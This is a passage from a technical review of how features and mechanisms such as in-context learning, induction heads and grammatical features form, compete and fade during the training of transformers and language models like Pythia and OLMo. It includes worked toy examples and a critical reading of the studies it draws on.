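L₁ is the error of the in-context mechanism, which works only if a, b and c are all correct. L₂ is the error of constrained recall, which works only if d, b and c are. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, and the last term penalises the network for using a and d at once. The constant μ gives constrained recall an advantage in the long run, because only L₂ = 0 makes the first term zero. But d has 160 entries and a only 20, so the network learns d more slowly. In the simulation, the network had almost fully learned a after about 5,000 steps, but a then returned to zero as d grew.

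If μ is zero, the faster mechanism dominates permanently. In the original task, in-context learning has a disadvantage because it has to match two different images of the same character, whereas constrained recall matches an image to a fixed label. To test the prediction, the researchers removed this disadvantage by making the relevant image in the input identical to the one to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer setup of 2023. This is strong evidence that the decline depends on which strategy fits the data better in the end, and that long training alone does not cause it.

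### From a general solution to a special one

A similar change occurs in a problem whose competing solutions are known exactly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each y was t · x plus noise, where the task t was a list of eight numbers fixed within each sequence. The model had to infer t from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. Each sequence's task came from a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 across runs. In one further run, every sequence had a new task.

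One solution is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates t from the pairs alone and works for any task. The other averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. This is the most accurate solution on the training tasks, but it does worse on new ones. The two solutions become closer as the number of training tasks grows.

For intermediate values of M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the specialised solution. Their error on new tasks fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, by analogy with Bayesian statistics. In that theory, after n examples, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of

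nL + λ ln n

where L is its loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that the specialised solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 50. The general solution is then favoured until n reaches about 55,000, and the specialised one afterwards. Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of their transformers during training, and the results supported this account. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula explains why such a switch is plausible without predicting the step at which it happens.

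### Do the two-layer theories explain the transformers?

In both Imai and colleagues' equations and the transformers, the loss on the training distribution keeps falling while something general disappears. The two-layer networks also lose their features as their outgoing weights grow, and penalising large weights protected in-context learning in the 2023 experiments. Singh and colleagues also tested the penalty on separate parts of the network. It helped on the image encoder and on the layers that probably store memorised labels, but not on the attention layers alone. That fits the idea that the penalty works by hindering memorisation, whereas the two-layer theories give a different explanation.

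The weight-swapping experiments of 2025 are more direct evidence that transformers differ from the two-layer theories. In those theories, slow growth in the last layer drives the loss of the feature, so putting that layer's final weights into an earlier, well-aligned network would make the output far too large. In the small transformer, the second layer from the end of training worked well at almost every earlier stage, and the change took place in the first layer. The theoretical mechanism is therefore not known to operate in transformers, and it probably didn't in this one.

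There are several other explanations. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Chan and others in which in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, until the network has seen enough examples to memorise them. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the more radical proposal that the transient ability is a form of underfitting. On this view, the network moves towards the memorising solution from the start, but it learns the simplest parts first, and these happen to approximate the general solution. It loses no feature and only adds detail to a rough approximation. That could fit the regression task, where the two solutions are closely related. It fits the small transformer less well, because its first-layer heads changed what they did.

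Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is thinner. In the 2023 experiments, a large number of classes and a moderately uneven distribution both postponed the decline. Text has many rare words, so the decline could be hard to observe in language models even if it occurs. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a temporary failure in Pythia models early in training. The models had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", but for a time the models preferred "John", the name that had already appeared twice, even though their loss on ordinary text was falling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the attention head that later lowers the repeated name's score was lowering it only slightly at that stage. Accuracy fell below chance because one computation had developed before another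 that corrects it, much as a linear network briefly predicts that salmon can fly.

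## When do features form in language models?

Most of the evidence on when features form in language models comes from Pythia, because its checkpoints start at step 0 and are close together early on. Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M, with 98,304 features, and Pythia-6.9B, with 32,768. Both crosscoders covered 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, the end of training.

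### Initial and emergent features

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, because even an untrained network gives different words different activations. The decoder norms of these initialisation features dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then declined gradually. The second group, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different steps after that. Some appeared only late in training.

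Feature directions also changed most around step 1,000. The directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular. After that, they rotated slowly, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to the directions from just after step 1,000.

The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of a reorganisation than they seem. Ge and colleagues measured them on emergent features, which have near-zero norms before step 1,000, so their directions at that stage mean little. Two unrelated directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activations typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a crosscoder that fitted noise at the early checkpoints would also produce near-perpendicular directions. The whole activation space might also have rotated, changing the direction of every feature. The slow rotation after step 1,000 is more informative because the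 features have substantial norms by then.

Features that peaked later in training tended to be more complex, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between this score and the time of a feature's peak was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing. With only 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48.

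Three well-studied types of feature formed in a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to a word because of the word before it, arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features and context-sensitive features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction feature responds when a word occurs again, such as the second "Harry" in a text that has already mentioned Harry Potter, and helps the model predict "Potter". A context-sensitive feature is active through long stretches of one kind of text. It makes sense that induction features formed after previous-token features if induction relies on information about previous tokens, as earlier research had found.

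Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behavior. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", Pythia-160M has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Removing a few dozen of the most influential features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only those features restored it. In another task, where the model had to work out who receives a drink from John, it needed the top features, but they were not enough on their own.

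### Learning word frequencies first

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that during these steps the model learns how often words and pairs of words occur. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

To test the idea, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

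Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the model's distribution and Q the true one. It is zero when the two are the same. If one word makes up 90% of a text and another 10%, a model that gives each a probability of 50% scores 0.51. In both Pythia models, the divergences for single tokens and for pairs fell quickly to low values. Meanwhile, the training loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach from these frequencies alone.

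The second piece of evidence concerns how features share the available space. If dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at some checkpoint, and d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two equally strong features that point the same way have ½ each. The total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the model's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialisation features move closer together to make room for the emergent ones. The trend in this total is better evidence than its value, because the relative sizes of two features' decoder norms are partly arbitrary.

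The frequency measurements are good evidence that models learn simple statistics first, but the network already has some features at this stage, because it has to detect the current token to predict from token pairs. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features exist from initialisation, so the change at step 1,000 is mainly in the later layers.

### Is step 1,000 special?

The checkpoints nearest the turning point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the features could have started to form at any step between 512 and 2,000.

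Features in Pythia might begin to form near step 1,000 because that is when the training steps become large enough. The learning rate warms up until step 1,430. If the rate rises linearly, the first 1,000 steps add up to only about 350 steps at the full rate, and the first 512 steps to about 92.

The turning point was the same in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, but they used the same learning-rate schedule. It also stayed the same when Ge and colleagues fitted the crosscoder on different text, which tests the crosscoder rather than the cause of the change. A GPT-2 model trained at Stanford provides more relevant evidence. Its emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000, but that comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of warmup. In *Learning to Read Out*, halving a small model's warmup did not change the timing of its readout features, but the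 experiment did not track features in the hidden layers. Warmup therefore remains a plausible explanation for part of the timing.

### How long features last

Ge and colleagues defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeded 0.3. Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, but that doesn't mean they lasted for 60% of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, in the first 7% of the run. A feature that lasted from step 0 to step 9,000 would be present at 63% of the checkpoints, while one that lasted from step 14,000 to the end would be present at only 38%, despite lasting 14 times as long.

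The conclusion that most features persist still holds. A feature that starts at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, and it must be present at 20 of them to pass 60% of all checkpoints. Crosscoders also sometimes split one lasting concept into several features, which makes lifetimes look too short.

### Do features form suddenly?

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that most features form gradually. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint of Pythia-410M, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder so that each feature would keep its position in the dictionary. They distinguished token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related words. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, responded to both "authentication"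 and the program command "getRole()".

To measure how well formed a feature was, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most strongly at the end of training and traced their activations back through the earlier checkpoints. Its progress at step t was

M(t) = (average similarity among the 25) − (average similarity among random tokens)

Token-level features usually scored high from the start. Concept-level features started low, rose and then levelled off, and most of the curves were smooth.

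The smooth curves don't prove that features form gradually. If the 25 examples came together one at a time, their average similarity would rise smoothly even though each example joined abruptly. The curves also use a logarithmic scale for training steps, so a change between steps 500 and 2,000 looks gradual even though it takes only about 1% of the run. Because the examples come from the final checkpoint, the measure also can't detect features that formed and later disappeared.

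Ge and colleagues instead measured the time from a feature's first appearance to its peak, and found that some features form gradually and others abruptly. But after step 47,000 their checkpoints are almost 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that forms in 100 steps can look the same as one that takes 10,000.

In the solvable two-matrix linear network, a feature with s = 1 and an initial strength of 0.001 rises from 10% to 90% of its final strength in slightly less than a doubling of training time. Pythia's earliest checkpoints are a factor of two apart, so a feature that formed this suddenly would seem to jump from one checkpoint to the next. Some features in language models probably form suddenly and others gradually, but the existing checkpoints are too sparse to determine how many form suddenly.

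Xu and colleagues also found that many features kept changing direction after their meanings had stabilized, and that the directions settled only late in training. Retraining the autoencoder at each checkpoint could cause some of this drift, but Ge and colleagues also saw slow rotation when they used a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. The falling learning rate may partly explain the late settling. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that semantic structure in OLMo-2-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, converged as the learning rate approached zero.

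### From particular words to grammatical roles

A feature can be present in the activations without affecting the output, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks when features become causally important for grammar. It fits small crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time, using models with about one billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families.

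The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. For each sentence, they computed

m = ln p(wrong verb) − ln p(correct verb)

A feature's effect is the change in m when its activation is set to zero, so a positive effect means the feature helps the model choose correctly. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients. They calculated a feature's share at each checkpoint by dividing the size of its effect there by the sum of its effect sizes at all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints gets shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

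The table gives some of the shares for Pythia-1B, which was trained on 286 billion tokens at about 2 million per step. The three checkpoints are therefore at about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
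| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This range includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Accuracy then stayed about the same for the rest of training, but the features behind it continued to change. Many of the 100 most influential features were important at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost only at one point or the other. Influence generally shifted from detectors for particular words and fragments to detectors for grammatical classes.

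OLMo-1B changed in a similar way over a longer period. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until the end of training at 3 trillion. More abstract features continued to appear, such as one for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or skills.

BLOOM-1B, which was trained on text in many languages, at first had separate features for individual languages, such as one that detected main verbs only in English. Later features worked across languages, including one that responded to "chief" in English and "jefe" in Spanish. For agreement in number, the languages shared more of their most important features at 341 billion training tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had dipped slightly at 55 billion, so the increase wasn't steady. Hindi and Arabic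 shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared concerned punctuation or brackets.

The general trend is more reliable than the history of any one feature. For example, the feature for "man" seems to lose its influence and then regain it, but this may be an artefact, because features important only at the first and last checkpoints were rare and mostly hard to interpret. People also had to decide what each feature meant, and features from early checkpoints are harder to label, which could explain part of the apparent shift towards grammar.

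Bayazit and colleagues' result and Xu and colleagues' finding that token-level features often persist can both hold, because a detector for one word can survive while the model relies on it less for grammar. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much more a model can represent than it uses. The study divided the activations of seven models into components and looked for small selections that preserved either the activations or the model's predictions. Typically, 6.6% of the available components were enough to preserve the predictions, with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy, while the selections that preserved the activations kept 73%. The selections changed differently over training in different models, which is evidence against a single point at which features become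 useful.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Another way to study the timing is to measure the activations as a whole, which avoids having to identify individual features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the activations effectively use. If pᵢ is the share of their variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

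exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6.

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations in OLMo-2 and Pythia models and found three phases. During warmup, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. The rank then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. The phases appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last.

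The Pythia models learned short word sequences during the expansion. To measure this, the researchers compared each model's predictions with those of a program that finds the longest matching sequence in the training data and predicts what usually follows it. On the quiz questions, the match was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. Agreement with this program peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the quiz questions rose mainly after that, during the compression. Together with Ge and colleagues' results, this suggests that models first learn the frequencies of words and word pairs, then short sequences, and then how to use longer contexts.

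A small linear model shows how all three phases could arise. It is a classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the loss language models also use. The common classes separate first, and the representation expands as the model becomes more confident about them. The rare classes separate later. Because there are fewer dimensions than classes, the model has to reuse existing directions, and the stronger ones grow faster, so the effective rank falls again. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or there were enough dimensions for all of them. With squared error, the representation only expanded. The equations use a constant learning rate, so an initial phase like the one in the language models doesn't require warmup, though the two coincided there.

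The effective rank doesn't show which features a network has, because it would stay the same if one feature replaced another of equal strength in a similar position. The directions with the most variance are also not the most useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions of Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 84% to 23%, but removing only those ten left it at 85%. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

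There may also be more than three phases. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports phases of expansion and compression in OLMo-2 and in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model. Smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, possibly because their first public checkpoints come late.

### Other families and larger models

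Ge and colleagues could not look for the turning point in OLMo or BLOOM because the earliest public checkpoints come too late in training. It is therefore uncertain whether features in these model families start to form after a similar number of tokens or a similar fraction of training.

Existing comparisons conflict on whether timing depends on the number of tokens or the fraction of training completed. Pythia's turning point comes after about 2 billion tokens, 0.7% of the way through training. OLMo-1B's accuracy on verb agreement also first improved at around 2 billion tokens, but this was less than 0.1% of its training, which favours the number of tokens. The readout results favour the fraction of training, because the readout reorganised at similar fractions of the Pythia and OLMo-2-7B runs, but after about 1 to 3 billion tokens in Pythia and about 40 to 120 billion in OLMo-2-7B. The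 OLMo-2-7B result may be due to chance, however. The runs also differed in that nearly all the readout features of Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

The order in which abilities appear is more consistent than their timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on text and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. They mostly learned tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the separate skills. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81.

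That agreement depends on when a task counts as learned. It held when the threshold was a fixed accuracy, but not when it was a given fraction of each model's own best accuracy. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place in the ranking. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are hard for every model. Because the study measured outputs, it shows when abilities appeared but not when the features behind them formed.

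*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks how OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters learned to use labels given in the prompt. Both models could copy a repeated label by the first checkpoint tested, step 10,000. Switching off 16 attention heads that detect repeated tokens removed this ability. The models next learned not to copy when no label was repeated. The larger model mostly did this by 42 billion training tokens, while the smaller one took between 315 and 839 billion. Finally, the larger model learned to retrieve the label for the right class, with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens. The smaller model never learned to do this.

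Some abilities may therefore require a minimum model size as well as enough training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) similarly found that OLMo-2 models smaller than 32 billion parameters did not reliably learn to compare the areas of countries. In its controlled experiments, models learned such comparisons in three phases, and in one phase they relied on how often each name appeared in the training text.

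Other studies find that simpler linguistic structure develops early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo models learned how words are built well before their representations of word meanings stabilised. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examined the number of directions in which activations vary around each point in Pythia and Apertus, a Swiss model family. The links between this number and the linguistic properties of the text developed fairly early and persisted.

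Models can still change after early structure forms. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) estimated how much each neuron in the feed-forward layers of OLMo-2-7B matters for the loss. In a typical layer of the finished model, the top 1% of neurons accounted for 72% of the total estimated importance. This concentration developed gradually, but the membership of the top group didn't settle until fairly late in training.

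*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that a model's behaviour can also switch back and forth during training. In one test, the examples in the prompt had swapped labels, such as "negative" for a positive review. OLMo-3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus models (8 and 70 billion) alternated between following the examples and giving the usual labels as training progressed. The OLMo-3-32B checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better across the study's tests than the one from 4.9 trillion.

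## How do forming features help or hinder one another?

In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features formed before induction features, but the two could have formed independently. To test whether the earlier features made the later ones possible, researchers have to change how one feature forms and see whether the other changes too. They have done this most thoroughly for induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

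### Why an induction head needs a previous-token head

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together.

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches another "Mrs". An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and takes information from the positions that match. The key at "Dursley" would normally describe only "Dursley", so a query for "Mrs" would not match it. But a previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "Dursley" that the word before it was "Mrs". An induction head can then match the new "Mrs" to that position and copy "Dursley" to the output.

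Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from different layers, showed neither change. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

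Both changes might have had a common cause, such as the network learning to combine its layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key mixes in the key before it:

k′ⱼ = g kⱼ + (1 − g) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own g, a number between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" without any previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the lack of previous-token information had been delaying or preventing the formation of induction heads.

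*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing heads from a finished model is a weaker test, because it shows only what the model relies on at that checkpoint. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B, and accuracy on an artificial induction task fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads instead left it at 4.40%. In OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 1% to zero. These results are consistent with induction relying on previous-token heads, but both models could barely do the task before any heads were removed.

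### Supplying part of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the dependence inside an otherwise normal training run. As in the 2025 study of competing strategies, a two-layer transformer was given two labelled images and had to label a third, but here the labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could find the answer only in the context. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the model was picking blindly between the two labels, then rose suddenly to almost 100%.

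The researchers repeated the training with some internal computations fixed at their correct values from the start, so the network had to learn only the rest. In the normal run, the sudden change took about 200,000 steps. When they supplied everything the previous-token head does, the change took about 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation and left only the copying of the label to be learned, the plateau vanished and the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the plateau occurs because the previous-token computation, the matching and the copying must develop together.

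A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose that three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, and that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and similar equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, the product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. If c is 1 from the start, it takes 4.6, and if both b and c are, it takes 0.7. Each unfinished part slows the others down, just as small weights in one layer of a deep linear network slow the other layers. The effect in the transformer was much less extreme.

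Heads that do the same job can also speed up training, even when the trained network depends little on any one of them. The network had three previous-token heads and several induction heads, and each previous-token head could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head, the network still learned the task, but later. Removing any single second-layer head from the finished network lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

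### Changing the date through the training data

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the date depends on the training settings and not noticeably on the size of the model. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, they predict that induction heads start to form after

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

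steps. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23%, but it increases the number of tokens by about 55%, so whether the heads form "earlier" depends on the clock. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

For Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads begin to strengthen at about 390 steps. This can be well before they are fully formed or before a crosscoder finds many induction features. Because the range is so wide, the correlation can also be high even if the formula has a sizeable error for any one model.

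Induction heads also need repetition in the data. In artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens reappeared. In natural text, more sequences with repeated word pairs made the heads strengthen faster but had no clear effect on when they began to form.

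In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample strengthened a given head, then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Many influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so these samples mainly affected the timing.

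When induction heads formed earlier or later, so did in-context learning. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence for a link, but accept that the two may have hidden common causes. For example, repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in a way that doesn't involve induction heads.

A related experiment suggests that induction heads in turn help previous-token heads form. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and changed how much certain tokens counted in the loss, mainly those that completed a repeated pair. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of four, they formed earlier and became stronger, and there were often three instead of one or two. The previous-token heads changed in a similar way, even though they come first in the circuit. This may be because a previous-token head receives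 a stronger gradient once a later head can use its output, but the reweighted tokens could also have trained the previous-token heads in some other way.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) applied the same general idea to models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, leaving selected tokens out of the loss to suppress copying throughout training.

A longer context can speed up or slow down the formation of induction heads, depending on the task. In Aoyama and colleagues' language models, longer contexts mostly made the heads form in fewer steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a minimal task, the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that such results conflict because a longer context makes it harder to find the right earlier token, but in natural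 text it also brings more tokens per step and more repetition.

### When one solution blocks another

Two mechanisms can share one part of a network and compete for another. Singh and colleagues (2025) found this with in-context learning and constrained recall, which relies on memorised labels. They also gave constrained recall a head start by training a model first with data on which only that strategy worked, then with data that allowed both. In-context learning appeared for a time if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched after constrained recall had fully formed. They attribute this to competition within the network. Another possible reason is that a model that already gives the right answers has little error left from which to learn a second strategy.

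### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns quickly can slow the learning of other features by removing the error that would have driven it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. It considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another, and showed that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

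The cause is easiest to see with cross-entropy loss and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. If f is the network's output, the margin m = yf says how strongly the network favours the right answer. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the error signal, which multiplies every gradient from that example, is

1/(1 + e^m) = 1 − p

where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At a margin of 0 the error signal is 0.5. At a margin of 4 it is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. It makes no difference which feature produced the margin.

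Suppose that a network has to distinguish cows from camels, and that in the training photographs both the background and the animal's shape always give the right answer. The background has strength 3 and the shape has strength 1. If feature i has strength sᵢ and weight wᵢ, it contributes zᵢ = sᵢwᵢ to the margin, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

dzᵢ/dt = sᵢ²(1 − p)

The background's contribution thus grows nine times as fast as the shape's. Starting from zero, the contributions are as follows.

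| Time | Background | Shape | Shape, if it were the only clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 8.29 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

At time 10, the network assigns a probability of 99% to the right answer on its training photographs. But for a photograph of a cow in a desert, its margin is 0.46 − 4.11 = −3.65, and it assigns a probability of 97% to "camel". If it had learned from shape alone for the same length of time, it would assign a probability of 90% to "cow".

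The weaker feature, shape, never stops growing in this example. Once the margin is large, it grows roughly as ln(10t), and shape always contributes a tenth of it. Shape's contribution therefore grows at a rate of about 0.1/t, which is scale-free slowing. Someone who looked only at late training might conclude that the shape feature had settled, when its error signal had only become very small.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general analysis, with a penalty on large weights so that training has an endpoint. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled because they share training examples. In the idealised deep linear network, by contrast, each mode has its own error and learning one doesn't slow the others.

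The proof assumes lazy training, so it concerns how much a network uses features it already has and doesn't directly explain whether a new feature forms. But the paper also reports the effect in ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, Adam and several common regularisation methods didn't help.

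Penalising the size of the outputs instead of the weights did help. In the theory, this makes each example's error signal independent of the other examples, and in the experiment the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Starvation can be useful, though, when the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data, because ignoring weaker features can then prevent overfitting.

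Language models also train with cross-entropy, so an easy clue to the next token could slow the learning of a harder one. But these experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how much this matters in language models.

### A scaffold of early features?

Stecher and colleagues propose that a few early features support much of what a language model develops later. They matched features across seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and picked out those that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They call these features "carriers" and the full set the "scaffold". They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

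By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were present. The definition of a carrier partly guarantees this early start, since a feature that lasts through four checkpoints must exist by step 40,000, 28% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, the number of carriers present by step 1,000 is 37 whether the definition requires four, five or all six checkpoints. The paper reports that stricter definitions strengthen the pattern, since the share present by step 1,000 rises to 86% with five checkpoints and 100% with six. But the share rises only because the stricter definitions exclude features that started later.

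Features active on a wide range of tokens lasted longer. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied. Survival at that rate would leave hundreds of features, far more than the 51 carriers, so the carriers must have met further criteria. One, given in an appendix, is that a carrier's firing pattern contains those of many other features.

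### Firing patterns settle before directions

A feature's firing pattern is which tokens activate it and how strongly. For most carriers, the firing pattern at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with the final one, but the decoder direction was still almost unrelated to its final value and kept changing for the rest of training. Xu and colleagues had also found that directions settle after meanings do.

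The way Stecher and colleagues matched features exaggerates this difference. They matched by firing pattern, so only features whose firing patterns had changed little could count as carriers. They did not require the features' directions to have changed little as well.

Replacing the carriers' directions in the final model with their directions from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 nats in Pythia-410M, at least as much as removing the carriers did. The old directions were therefore of no use to the final model. This result is consistent with each feature having improved its direction separately, but also with the whole activation space having rotated.

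Stecher and colleagues could also predict from firing patterns at step 1,000 which features would become carriers. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen future carrier scores higher than a randomly chosen other feature 80% of the time. However, future carriers made up only 1.2% of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M. Just four of the 37 highest-scoring features became carriers, which is about nine times as many as expected by chance.

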